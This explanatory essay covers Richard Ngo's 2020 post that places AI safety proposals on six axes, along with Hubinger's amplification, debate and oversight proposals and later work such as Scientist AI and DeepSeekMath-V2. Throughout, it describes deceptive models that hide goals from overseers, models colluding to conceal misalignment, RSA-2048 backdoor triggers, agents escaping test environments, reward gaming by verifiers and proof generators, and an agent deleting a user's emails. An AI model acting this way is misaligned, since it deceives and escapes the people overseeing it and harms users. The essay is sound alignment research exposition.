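# Richard Ngo's "A space of proposals for building safe advanced AI" (2020)

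## The eleven proposals that Ngo set out to organise

"A space of proposals for building safe advanced AI" is a short post that Richard Ngo published on 10 July 2020 on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make AI systems do what people want. The post is about proposals, meaning full plans for training a powerful AI system that is meant to be safe. According to 80,000 Hours, Ngo was then a research engineer on DeepMind's safety team for artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can handle most of the tasks people can). The Org's *Richard Ngo* dates his DeepMind job from October 2018 to September 2020.

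Ngo wrote the post in reply to Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), which had compared eleven proposals six weeks earlier, on 29 May. Ngo liked the survey but was a little confused about the choice of proposals. Most of them combined a few recurring parts, and the same parts could make up many other proposals. So he looked for the dimensions along which the proposals differ, and came up with six. The parts need explaining first, because the dimensions make little sense without them.

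Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, judges every proposal on four criteria. Two of them concern safety. Outer alignment is whether the training objective is one we would want a system to pursue. Inner alignment is whether the trained system pursues that objective. Suppose a company trains an assistant to maximise customer ratings. If flattery is the surest way to get a high rating, the objective is bad and outer alignment fails. If the objective is sound but the assistant has learned some other goal that happened to earn good ratings during training, inner alignment fails. Hubinger thinks most earlier work had focused on outer alignment and neglected inner alignment.

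The other two criteria concern whether anyone would use the method. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could train a system this way without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system could do the work that people want advanced AI to do. Hubinger includes them because safety alone is easy to achieve. A plan to build nothing adds no risk, but it leaves the world just as exposed to everyone else's AI.

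In a later podcast interview, AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), Ngo said he had been moving away from a clean split between outer and inner alignment. He thought a real system would probably fall somewhere between one guided entirely by its reward function and one that no longer refers to the reward at all.

### Supervising a model that may outgrow its supervisor

Most of the eleven proposals address the same problem. People can train a model by showing it good answers or by grading its answers, but they need another method when the questions are too hard for them to answer or grade. The common approach is to let the current model help. Hubinger writes Amp(M), the "amplification" of M, for the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M.

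Suppose a couple wants to know which of three flats to rent. The human asks the model M how long the commute from each flat would take, what the bills would be, and whether any lease contains an odd clause, then weighs the replies and writes a recommendation. That whole procedure is Amp(M), and the hope is that it gives better answers than the human or M would alone. The trainers use it to train the next version of the model, M\*, which then replaces M as the human's helper, and the cycle repeats. Three of the methods on Hubinger's list differ only in what M\* learns from Amp(M).

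In imitative amplification, the trainers train M\* to imitate Amp(M). The human has to produce the recommendation about the flats, with M's help, and M\* learns to give the same recommendation straight from the question. With unlimited data, model size and training time, the process would converge on what the researcher Paul Christiano calls HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), an enormous tree of people who answer questions by consulting one another. The method is comparatively easy to reason about because this limit contains only humans. That also restricts what the method can solve, since imitation will not supply a flash of insight that no tree of people could reproduce by breaking a problem into smaller questions.

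Approval-based amplification trains M\* to maximise the approval of Amp(M). Here M\* proposes a flat, and the human, using M to check the commute and the lease, says how good the proposal is. The human now only has to recognise the best answer, not find it. Hubinger expects that this could train models more efficiently and produce ideas that no human would have had. However, M\* is now also rewarded for answers that merely sound convincing. The limit becomes a tree with models throughout, each trained to win approval, instead of a tree of humans, and Hubinger thinks it would be quite difficult to guarantee that such a tree is outer aligned.

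In recursive reward modelling, the trainers first fit a reward model, a separate learned scorer, to the judgements of Amp(M), and then train M\* to score highly on it. M\* might run the whole flat hunt, writing to agents, booking viewings and negotiating the rent. The human, again with M's help, judges how the attempts turned out, and the reward model learns from those judgements. Because the score can cover a long series of actions, M\* can learn long-term strategies that approval of single steps would not encourage. Hubinger counts this as both a gain in capability and a possible source of danger.

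In the 2022 AXRP interview, Ngo used two main ideas to explain why amplification makes the resulting system safer. The first was that imitation can be very powerful without being equally dangerous, since the system aims to resemble people instead of optimising for some target. The second was that splitting tasks into pieces extends what humans can do. He did not think either idea came near to a complete solution.

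Debate has the same aim but uses a different method. In the version Hubinger describes, two copies of one model, called Alice and Bob, argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, and training rewards the copy that persuades the judge. Suppose Alice recommends the second flat, Bob points out that the landlord can end the lease at two months' notice, and Alice replies. The judge doesn't need to master tenancy law, only to decide which of them argued better. Each debater can also cross-examine a copy of the other from earlier in the debate, which makes it harder for either to change its position unnoticed. Each can also inspect the other's internal workings for signs of deception and show the judge what it finds.

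Debate then depends on whether honest, helpful argument is the best way to win, which Hubinger leaves open. Some true positions may be harder to defend than false ones, for instance because the argument for them is more complex. Debate has the strongest theoretical case of the group on capability. With cross-examination, arbitrarily strong debaters can convince a judge with modest computing power of the answer to any problem in NEXP, a vast class that includes very hard problems. Approval-based amplification and recursive reward modelling have comparable results only for NP, the much smaller class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Hubinger allows that the practical difference might be minimal, since no real model will be arbitrarily strong.

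Ngo's post treats debate as a fourth variant of amplification, in which M\* learns to win debates against Amp(M). A reader objected that M\* debates itself, not Amp(M). Ngo answered that the description fits if one calls the judge plus one debater Amp(M), because M\* has to satisfy a human who has a model's help in finding flaws. The reader agreed that this was a reasonable way to see it. This view of debate lets Ngo describe each of the four recursive techniques, in which the current model helps to supervise its successor, in one line.

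### Catching what the objective misses

Each recursive technique supplies an objective, but none guarantees that the trained model has adopted it. Hubinger worries most about a deceptive model, which pursues some other goal and behaves well in training only to get through it. He therefore pairs each recursive technique with one of three robustness techniques, which are methods for catching or preventing dangerous behaviour that the training objective alone would miss.

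Transparency tools, also called interpretability tools, are methods for understanding what happens inside a neural network. In the simplest arrangement, people train a model, inspect it, and start over if they find something wrong. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah compares this to a "mulligan", a golfer's free second shot. Intermittent oversight spreads the inspections throughout training and gives the inspector help. Each time M replaces an older version as the target for imitation, Amp(M) searches M for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour, using transparency tools and inputs designed to provoke it. Relaxed adversarial training makes inspection part of the training itself, by training M both to do its task and to lower the probability of catastrophe as Amp(M) assesses it.

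Checking a model without training it on the check only tells people whether to carry on. The check may also come too late, because a model that has already become deceptive could disguise its workings before anyone looks. Training on the check pushes against deception from the beginning, so that ideally the model never becomes deceptive. It also makes the model more likely to pass, which helps competitiveness. But a pass is then weaker evidence of safety, because training may produce a model whose internals satisfy the overseer without being safe. Hubinger does not settle which risk is worse.

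Hubinger does suggest a way to make either method easier. The overseer could verify some simpler property that rules out deception, rather than look for deception directly. He proposes myopia, meaning that the model chooses each output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would say, and not by the output's later effects. Such a model should have no reason to deceive. A reader of the blog version, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, showed why this shortcut may be needed. Suppose the newest model realises that its goals differ from the human's and decides to hide the fact. The human asks the previous model to help examine it, and while doing so the previous model has the same realisation and makes the same decision. Hubinger agreed that this would be a problem, thought it could be quite difficult to catch in advance, and returned to myopia as a way to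 avoid it.

### The full list

Ngo started from a grouping of the eleven proposals by Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research in the field. Seven proposals combine a recursive technique with a robustness technique, two combine a non-recursive technique with a robustness technique, and two fit neither pattern. The numbering of the proposals is Hubinger's, and he chose it for ease of explanation, not as a ranking.

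| No. | Main training method | Robustness technique | Shah's group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reinforcement learning among many agents | Transparency tools | Non-recursive |
| 2 | Imitative amplification | Intermittent oversight | Recursive |
| 3 | Imitative amplification | Relaxed adversarial training | Recursive |
| 4 | Approval-based amplification | Relaxed adversarial training | Recursive |
| 5 | Microscope AI | (part of the method) | Other |
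| 6 | STEM AI | (part of the method) | Other |
| 7 | Narrow reward modelling | Transparency tools | Non-recursive |
| 8 | Recursive reward modelling | Relaxed adversarial training | Recursive |
| 9 | Debate | Transparency tools | Recursive |
| 10 | Amplification with an added reinforcement learning objective | Relaxed adversarial training | Recursive |
| 11 | Amplification alongside reinforcement learning | Relaxed adversarial training | Recursive |

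Proposal 1 uses reinforcement learning, or training by reward, in an environment that favours honesty, cooperation and acceptance of correction, roughly as evolution made humans cooperative. Hubinger refers to an earlier post by Ngo, "Multi-agent safety", for a fuller discussion. One of Hubinger's worries is that the agents might learn to cooperate with each other but not with humans. Proposal 7, narrow reward modelling, trains a reward model and an agent for one domain, and trains the agent to halt when it meets a situation too unlike those it has seen. People inspect both the reward model and the agent without the help of another model.

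In microscope AI, people train a model only to predict some body of data, study its internals to see what it has learned, and then make decisions themselves instead of having an AI act. STEM AI trains a model only on science, engineering and mathematics, on the theory that a system with no knowledge of humans will be bad at deceiving them. Such a system cannot help with alignment research, because that would require thinking about people.

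These two proposals also show a weakness in the first criterion. Hubinger judges outer alignment by how a model would behave if it did perfectly on its objective. He thinks both proposals probably fail this test, although either might be safe in practice. Shah replied, in a comment on the blog version, that perfect behaviour can be strange in ways that may not matter. For almost any loss function (the error score that training minimises), the perfect policy is arguably to tamper with the score so that it is always zero. That would count against every proposal on the list about equally, which suggests the test is too strict to distinguish workable proposals from hopeless ones.

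Proposal 10 trains a single model M to do three things at once: imitate Amp(M), lower the assessed probability of catastrophe, and give answers that help the human score well at a separate task with its own reward. That task could be the debate game. The extra reward might teach M to explain itself clearly, since the human has to act on what it says, but it might equally teach M to manipulate the human.

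The eleventh proposal uses two models. An agent, π, learns a task by reinforcement learning while Amp(M) monitors it for signs of danger. M is a question-answerer trained by imitative amplification, and it is also trained to give the human the information needed to predict what π will do. At the end, the developers discard π and deploy only M, which by then should have passed on much of π's knowledge. The main weakness is that, before it is discarded, a sufficiently capable and deceptive π could tamper with M's training or break out of its test environment.

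Ngo's puzzlement at the list is understandable, because four recursive techniques and three robustness techniques give twelve possible pairs, and only five of them appear. Nothing rules out the other seven. Hubinger himself notes, for example, that recursive reward modelling would also work with intermittent oversight. When a reader asked how many proposals a complete list would need, he answered in the comments on *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that many of the missing ones would just recombine existing parts, and that he hadn't felt they would add much. He also thought that the field had not yet explored the full range of approaches possible within current machine learning, and he later added a note pointing to two newer proposals, "Imitative Generalization" and "AI safety via market making".

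## Placing a proposal on the six axes

Each of Ngo's six axes describes how much a proposal relies on one thing. A proposal can be more or less supervised, structured, adversarial, language-based, interpretability-dependent and environment-dependent. For each axis, Ngo describes in a few sentences which proposals lie towards the ends, without giving units or scores. To place a new proposal, it helps to ask of each axis what the proposal would lose if the thing it relies on were poor or missing.

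### The axes in order

The supervised axis measures reliance on high-quality supervision by a human, who may have a model's help. Imitative amplification demands the most, because the supervisor must identify a good action at every step. Approval-based amplification needs a supervisor who can recognise a good action at every step, which should be easier. Standard reinforcement learning needs one who can recognise a good outcome. In the flat hunt, the supervisor would write every email to the letting agents under imitative amplification, approve each draft under approval-based amplification, and only look over the flat at the end under standard reinforcement learning. Multi-agent training, microscope AI and STEM AI don't even require a supervisor who can recognise a good outcome.

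The structured axis measures how much of the work of alignment depends on setting up a specific structure. A plan is less structured if it would still be safe when the same models interacted freely. Ngo puts recursive reward modelling near the top, because it constructs a tree of agents that each carry out a specific subtask. Debate comes somewhat lower, because its tree of all possible arguments and replies is only implicit, and an actual debate follows one path through it. Other kinds of amplification range from a human asking M a couple of clarifying questions, which needs hardly any structure, to a human running many copies of M in a hierarchy, which needs a lot. Multi-agent training is highly unstructured by default, since many of the agents' incentives emerge from how they interact.

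A proposal is adversarial to the extent that it depends on AIs competing with each other during training. The test is whether training would still work without opponents. Debate and multi-agent training would not work, and Ngo calls both strongly adversarial. Microscope AI and STEM AI are the least adversarial. How adversarial the others are depends on how much they use adversarial training, in which one system searches for inputs that make another misbehave and the trainers penalise the misbehaviour.

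The language axis measures how much a proposal relies on natural language for interaction. The test is whether the proposal could work with a system that only exchanged formulas or moved a robot arm. Debate relies heavily on language, and so does amplification in practice. STEM AI relies little on language, and Ngo puts everything else in the middle, depending on the tasks used in training. He gives no further reasons, but it is probably because a judge has to follow an argument, while working on a proof or a protein structure takes little conversation.

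Interpretability-dependence is how much a proposal relies on people's ability to understand the inside of a neural network. In Ngo's view, some proposals don't rely on this at all, while microscope AI depends on it entirely because it needs a detailed understanding of the model's cognition. He expects adversarial training, relaxed or not, to require the even harder ability to generate examples of misbehaviour. It also needs tools that can run frequently during training, whereas in theory people could analyse a microscope AI just once.

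An example from Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* shows why this is hard. Suppose a deceptive model misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number whose factors nobody knew when he wrote. No adversary can produce such an input during training, but one may well appear after release, once somebody publishes the factors. The relaxed method therefore lets the adversary describe such an input ("an input that contains the factors") instead of producing it. The overseer must then estimate how the model would behave on that input without being able to test it. Hubinger thinks success is likely to depend heavily on transparency tools that a deceptive model cannot fool.

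The correct ranking could be the reverse of Ngo's. An overseer may only need to verify one property, such as myopia, while the user of a microscope AI wants to recover everything useful that the model has learned. Inspecting the model once would also not be enough for Hubinger's version of microscope AI, which uses transparency tools during training as well, to verify that the model performs no optimisation.

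The last axis, environment-dependence, is how much a system's safety depends on the specific environments or datasets used to train it, apart from the supervision. Ngo rates multi-agent training and STEM AI as heavily environment-dependent and the other proposals as less so. Multi-agent training needs an environment that rewards agents for cooperating, and STEM AI needs a dataset that excludes information about people.

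### Six proposals against the axes

The table shows where six of Hubinger's proposals fall on Ngo's six axes. Unlabeled entries are placements Ngo makes by name. "Default" marks placements that rest only on Ngo putting "everything else" there. "Inferred" marks placements based on a reading of Hubinger's descriptions, where Ngo gives none.

| Proposal | Supervised | Structured | Adversarial | Language-based | Interpretability-dependent | Environment-dependent |
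|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitative amplification with intermittent oversight | Highest | Varies | Low (inferred) | High | Middle (inferred) | Lower (default) |
| Debate with transparency tools | Middle (inferred) | Fairly high | High | High | Middle (inferred) | Lower (default) |
| Multi-agent training with transparency tools | Lowest | Low | High | Middle (default) | Middle (inferred) | High |
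| Narrow reward modelling with transparency tools | Middle (inferred) | Low (inferred) | Low (inferred) | Middle (default) | High (inferred) | Lower (default) |
| Microscope AI | Lowest | Low (inferred) | Lowest | Middle (default) | High | Lower (default) |
| STEM AI | Lowest | Low (inferred) | Lowest | Low | Middle (inferred) | High |

Ngo names the proposal in only 17 of the 36 cells, and he never mentions narrow reward modelling. Its row follows from Hubinger's version, where people have to judge the agent's behaviour and inspect both networks unaided. The proposal's default place on the last axis looks wrong, because the agent should halt in unfamiliar situations, which makes its safety depend a good deal on what its training contained.

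The interpretability column is mostly inferred, partly because Ngo usually discusses the recursive techniques without the robustness techniques they are paired with. Hubinger's full version of debate, for instance, has the debaters inspect each other. Hubinger notes that teaching them to do this is awkward, because examples of catching deception would seem to require deceptive models, which the trainers are trying to avoid creating.

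### Who judges a debate

Debate's place on the supervised axis is less certain than it appears in the table, because it depends on the judge. The reader who objected to Ngo's description of debate described M\* as debating itself with Amp(M) as judge, which gives the judge a model's help. Ngo thought the judge might simply be a human, since in the original formulation a person reads the transcript without assistance. He kept his own wording by counting the judge and one debater together as Amp(M).

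The reader accepted that but added that, in practice, the human judge's power limits the power of debate quite tightly. The judge would need some other technique, such as imitative amplification, to be able to supervise complex debates.

Whether the judge has M's help affects which debates the judge can supervise. In the debate over the second flat, where the landlord can end the lease at two months' notice, an unaided judge can settle the dispute as long as the debaters can explain the clause in terms the judge understands. If the dispute depends on case law that the judge can't follow, the better argument may lose. A judge with M's help can ask M what the cases mean, and so can supervise harder debates with less expertise. But the verdict then depends on M's honesty, and therefore on the method used to train M.

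A model can also be the judge. Human judges limit how many debates a training run can include, so Hubinger suggests training a model to predict their verdicts, but warns that this could raise its own safety concerns. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also used a trained judge model. The debates were about short stories, which the judge could see only through quotes the debaters chose. Training the debaters to win made the judge more accurate. The researchers could measure this accuracy because the reading-comprehension questions had known answers. Where nobody knows the answer, people would need another reason to trust the judge, so using a trained judge moves much of the supervision to an earlier stage without removing it.

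### Where placement goes wrong

Ngo calls his placements rough guidelines and says that comparisons of something as vague as "structuredness" will always be very subjective. Two careful readers could put imitative amplification at opposite ends of that axis if they imagined different conversations between the human and M.

The axes also overlap. Adversarial training counts towards the adversarial axis by definition, and it also raises interpretability-dependence because of the tools it needs. Replacing intermittent oversight with relaxed adversarial training, which is the only difference between Hubinger's second and third proposals, therefore moves a plan along both axes. Low supervision is more loosely connected to other axes. Of the three proposals that need the least supervision, multi-agent training and STEM AI rely heavily on their environments, and microscope AI relies heavily on interpretability.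 This is probably because something has to replace the supervisor's work, so a designer who wants less supervision will usually have to rely more on another part of the plan.

Microscope AI is also hard to place on the environment axis. Its purpose is to learn about a dataset, so a different dataset would yield different knowledge, but Ngo's "everything else" puts it among the less environment-dependent proposals. This placement makes sense if the axis concerns only safety. People expect microscope AI to be safe with any dataset because it doesn't act, whereas they expect STEM AI to be safe because its dataset leaves people out. But Ngo's definition refers to how much "the proposal" depends on its data, and most readers would take that to include the proposal's usefulness.

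The axes describe what a proposal relies on, not whether those things are reliable, so a low position isn't necessarily a good one. STEM AI looks undemanding because it is at or near the bottom of four axes. But Hubinger points out that a model which considers only things inside its scientific sandbox could still create other models that consider things outside it, and STEM AI's positions on the six axes don't show this danger. Approval-based amplification requires less of its supervisor than imitation does, but Hubinger warns that if it takes a long time to discover that some of its convincing ideas are bad, the method will at first look more capable than it is.

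### Scientist AI on the six axes

Scientist AI is newer than Ngo's post and is a good test of the axes because it resembles both microscope AI and STEM AI but is neither. It is a design for a system that predicts and explains but pursues no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a world model that generates theories to explain data, joined to an inference machine that answers questions. LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025, is now developing the design. The nonprofit started with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, summer 2026) presents the most detailed safety argument for Scientist AI so far.

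In the 2026 version, the developers first "contextualise" the training data, which means rewriting it to record who claimed what. For example, *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Sun does not revolve around the Earth, but it is true that Ptolemy wrote that it does. The developers reserve the plain factual form for measurements, proofs, the results of computations, and hypotheses whose truth the system has to work out.

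A network called the Predictor then learns to estimate how probable a statement is, given all this evidence. A second part, the Explainer, suggests hidden facts that might account for the evidence. If the data record that an author wrote X, one of the suggestions must be that X is true. This trains the Predictor to judge facts as well as to predict what people say. A guardrail then uses the Predictor to estimate how likely an answer is to cause harm, and the system withholds the answer if releasing it is too much riskier than staying silent.

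No training signal may ever depend on how the Predictor's answers affect the world. Bengio and his co-authors call this consequence invariance. A forecast that one candidate will win an election might help that candidate win, and a system rewarded when such forecasts come true could learn to steer elections. The Predictor may estimate the effect of its own forecast, but training must never favour the forecast for having had that effect.

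This proposal belongs near the bottom of the supervised axis, with microscope AI and STEM AI, because nobody grades its answers and its design rules out rewards for pleasing users. Contextualisation still requires some human judgement, since people or their software must determine which statements count as observations. Bengio and colleagues specify what that step must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm, so it is hard to guess how much expert labour it would take.

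Scientist AI is much more structured than either of the older proposals. Fornasiere and colleagues let the explaining part produce misleading or even self-serving arguments because a neutral estimator checks them. They compare this to proof systems in which a limited but trustworthy verifier tests the claims of a powerful, untrusted prover. Scientist AI is low on the adversarial axis because the two parts don't compete for a reward, though the arrangement looks a little like debate. Using the finished system to block another AI's actions wouldn't change this placement, because Ngo's axis covers only competition during training.

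Scientist AI differs most clearly from STEM AI on the language axis. It sits at the high end because every variable its Predictor reasons about has a name in ordinary language, mathematics or code, and its explanations consist of such statements. It differs most from microscope AI on interpretability. People have to decode a microscope AI's internal workings to extract knowledge from it, but they can ask a Scientist AI a question and inspect the statements behind its answer. Its dependence on interpretability tools is therefore low to middling. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network might still hold beliefs that no statement expresses. They argue that a hidden goal would have to show up in the explanations or in a sustained pattern of wrong predictions, and that their safety argument covers the second case.

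Environment-dependence is high, as it is for STEM AI, but Scientist AI's training data include what people write. This text is labelled as evidence about its writers, so that the model can understand their goals without adopting them. If this works, the system can reason about humans, which avoids STEM AI's biggest practical limitation. Bengio and colleagues accordingly list AI safety research among its uses. If the labelling fails, the system has learned a great deal about human deception, which a STEM AI's training data would have left out.

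Scientist AI also shares a difficulty with microscope AI. Hubinger doubted that anyone could cleanly separate modelling from optimising, because a model that can answer "what is the best action for this agent?" probably has to search for that action. In 2025 Bengio and his co-authors conceded a related risk of misuse, that someone could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next to achieve a goal and feeding back the results. For a public version, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest blocking questions about how agents would behave, which would help against misuse but also block some useful questions.

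None of these placements settles whether training would produce a safe Predictor. For that, Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

They sort all possible Predictors into bands by how well they do on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. For example, if at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

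How reassuring the inequality is depends on R and C. The argument is that R should be small because serious harm would take many coordinated underestimates of danger, a pattern that a random network is very unlikely to contain. C should be small because training receives no signal about consequences, so nothing in it directly favours dangerous Predictors. Training might still favour them by accident, if whatever makes them dangerous also helps them learn. This seems to be the argument's weakest point, since nobody knows how large such accidental effects would be in a network of useful size. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them. The case does not cover human misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents built on top of the Predictor.

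The argument also assumes that the Predictor would be safe behind the guardrail if it fully learned to make the best estimate from its data and starting assumptions. Hubinger raised a similar worry about microscope AI, citing an argument by Christiano which suggests that even perfect prediction might involve deceptive optimisation. Hubinger allowed that this might never happen in a real system.

LawZero also promotes Scientist AI as a monitor that would block harmful actions by other companies' AI systems. In that role it is closer to one of Hubinger's robustness techniques than to a full proposal. The monitored agent may have learned from millions of human ratings, so we can infer little about the combination from Scientist AI's low place on the supervised axis. Anyone placing the pair on Ngo's axes would have to assess the two systems together.

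## Generating new proposals and evaluating them

Ngo wanted the six axes to help people invent proposals as well as classify them. The easiest way to invent one is to recombine existing parts. The table shows which combinations of a recursive technique and a robustness technique appear on Hubinger's list, using his numbering.

| | Transparency tools | Intermittent oversight | Relaxed adversarial training |
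|---|---|---|---|
| Imitative amplification | – | 2 | 3 |
| Approval-based amplification | – | – | 4 |
| Recursive reward modelling | – | – | 8 |
| Debate | 9 | – | – |

Five of the twelve cells are full. Proposals 10 and 11 have no cell of their own because they are hybrids that add reinforcement learning to the components of proposal 3.

Less is missing than the seven gaps suggest, because the columns overlap. Intermittent oversight already uses transparency tools, and the three techniques differ mostly in whether a model helps with the inspection and whether training uses the result. For example, recursive reward modelling with intermittent oversight is proposal 8 without training on the overseer's verdict.

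Those two choices also allow a combination that has no column. In narrow reward modelling, Hubinger has a human inspect the networks unaided and feeds the human's judgement back into training, but no proposal on the list pairs this with a recursive technique. The pairing may be worth a closer look, because a helper that has become deceptive can't cover for its successor if the trainers don't use it for the inspection. The drawback is that the trainers would be ignoring a helper they already have, which looks like a step backwards.

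Ngo also used the axes to suggest three directions for research that go beyond filling in this table.

### Training with less structure and supervision

Ngo strongly agreed that less structured, less supervised and more environment-dependent training would become increasingly relevant, a view he attributed to a paper he cited. The paper was probably *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* by Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), which came out the month before his post. It is about open-ended search, a process that keeps producing new things without a fixed target, as biological evolution does. Researchers might use such a search to design neural networks, learning algorithms or, most ambitiously, AGI.

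Ecoffet and his co-authors distinguish three levels at which things can go wrong. The ideal objective is what the designer wants, the explicit incentives are what the search rewards, and the agent incentives are what the resulting agents pursue. They illustrate this by imagining that somebody set up evolution to produce beneficial intelligence. The explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, which has no obvious connection to that objective. The agents developed incentives such as hunger, which helped their ancestors survive but now contributes to obesity.

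In ordinary training, the reward is usually a direct translation of what the designer wants, while in open-ended search it is more of a guess about which conditions will eventually produce what the designer wants. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to the regulator of an economy. Open-ended search is so high on the environment axis because the designer has little to adjust besides the environment.

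Ngo also questions whether agents should always stick to their incentives. Humans use birth control and care about justice and art, and he thinks much of what is morally valuable came from outgrowing the drive to reproduce. This is a hopeful reading of a single case. Humans are also judging their own outcome, and a designer whose goal was reproduction would call it an inner alignment failure.

The evidence is mixed on whether anyone can steer such a process. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but the people who released cane toads in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the intended problem. Ecoffet and his co-authors therefore propose experiments on small systems. Researchers could run a search for a while, copy it into several runs with different random seeds, and measure how far the results diverge. They could also test whether a search can find a set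 of desirable solutions without ever trying an undesirable one.

Shah thought the safety work would be much like the work needed for AGI built by deep reinforcement learning. In the Alignment Newsletter's *Newsletter #115*, he wrote that the only differences he saw were in how hard the problems are. He was most enthusiastic about studying how environments shape agents, for instance which properties of an environment would make agents risk-averse.

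Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the worry more precise. They call a system open-ended if its outputs are both novel and learnable. Novel means that, for an observer whose knowledge stops at time t, there will always be later outputs that are harder to predict. Learnable means that an observer who has seen more of the history predicts later outputs better. Let R_t(A) be the harm that the observer at time t expects from output A. A safety check might pass every output for which R_t(A) ≤ ε, where ε is the most risk that people will accept. But the expected harm from a later output may exceed ε, so a check done once can't certify the system for good.

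The definition doesn't guarantee this. A program that composed ever stranger chess problems could be open-ended without hurting anyone. Sheth and her co-authors acknowledge that alignment failures don't follow from novelty and learnability alone. Their real-world examples come from systems that are only partly open-ended. In one, an agent built with the OpenClaw software began deleting a user's emails after it compressed its memory and lost an instruction to ask first.

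Sheth and colleagues also argue that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety must worsen the third. Their main example is OpenClaw's registry of add-on skills, which grew to more than 5,400 entries while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities. The fact that one registry grew faster than its security doesn't show that the trade-off is unavoidable.

Their suggested remedies include people who filter the outputs, monitors that use few resources and pass suspicious cases to monitors that use more, readable reasoning, and limits on how much more complex each output may be than the last. Most of these would move a system back towards more supervision, structure and interpretability on Ngo's axes. Six years after Ngo's post, work in this direction still consists largely of research proposals, and many of them would make the training less like the kind he expected to matter.

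### Amplification with better interpretability tools

Ngo next suggested taking each variant of amplification and asking how better interpretability would improve it. One example he had in mind was a tool that generates inputs on which a model misbehaves in a specific way. He didn't work through the variants, but the flat hunt gives an idea of what such a tool could do.

Under imitative amplification, the trainers could search for questions on which the new model hides a bad lease clause, and refuse to make it the next helper if they find any. Under approval-based amplification, where the danger is advice that only sounds convincing, they could look for cases where the model recommends a flat it predicts the couple will regret. In recursive reward modelling, they could search for disastrous flat hunts that the reward model scores highly. In debate, the tool could supply real examples of deception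 for the debaters to practise on.

Published results on this combination are hard to find. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) lists the two halves under separate headings, recursive oversight and understanding model cognition. Recursive oversight, like amplification, uses AI assistants to improve the training signal. Anthropic says understanding model cognition could improve oversight during training.

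The same list describes the difficulty of training probes, which are small classifiers that read a network's internal activity. A probe needs examples of bad behaviour to learn from. If the model hasn't produced any, researchers have to create artificial ones and then check that the probe also works on real ones. Ngo's imagined tool would remove much of this difficulty if it could reliably elicit real bad behaviour, but building it may be as hard as the original problem.

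### STEM AI with an opponent

Ngo's more speculative idea was to add an adversarial component to STEM AI, perhaps by partly imitating how humans do science. He suggested this to improve capability, since competition often makes agents better at what they do. Mathematics is an obvious place to try this, because one system can propose a proof while another looks for mistakes.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, built a system of this kind at the Chinese company DeepSeek. They started with 17,503 competition problems and had mathematicians score a sample of machine-written proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. They then trained a verifier to list the flaws in a proof and predict its score. The verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing the flaws, so they trained a meta-verifier to check whether the reported flaws were real. The average quality score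 of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the meta-verifier assigned those scores, so this is weaker evidence than a human check.

The researchers then used the verifier's score as the reward for a proof generator. At first the generator would call its own proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. So the researchers based about a quarter of its reward on how accurately it assessed itself, which meant that admitting an error earned more reward than hiding it. As the proofs improved, they used the harder ones to train the verifier. In the last two rounds, repeated machine checks replaced human labelling entirely. The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human scored 90.

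This is close to what Ngo asked for, but it isn't STEM AI. Shao and colleagues built it on a general language model, which has learned a great deal about people, and they trained the verifier to grade proofs as expert mathematicians do. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, likewise train a proof checker on labels that several language models agree on and that humans audit. Both checkers learn a human standard of what counts as a good proof. DeepSeek's setup is also only mildly adversarial, since its verifier is rewarded for accuracy, whether or not the generator fails.

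An earlier system, MINIMO, comes much closer to avoiding human models. In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) start with a randomly initialised network and give it only the axioms of a mathematical domain. Software restricts its output to well-formed statements. The network proposes a conjecture and then searches for a proof, and the formal system guarantees that any proof it finds is correct. It learns to propose conjectures that are provable but hard for its current ability, and these get harder as it improves. Failed searches are useful too, because the system can take something it did prove along the way and treat that as the goal.

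MINIMO improved in all three domains its creators tried: propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory. It also got better at proving theorems from a logic textbook that were not in its training. Humans supplied the axioms and the software, but no proofs. But these are small domains, and the strong competition results came from a system that started with a general language model.

Larger domains raise the question of which conjectures are worth proving. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) points out that rewarding an agent for reaching any new state works well in a maze but not in mathematics, where only some new states are interesting. Developers could train a model to predict what mathematicians find interesting, but that would mean modelling humans again. MINIMO avoids this by rewarding difficulty, but it may produce theorems that are hard to prove and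 interest no one.

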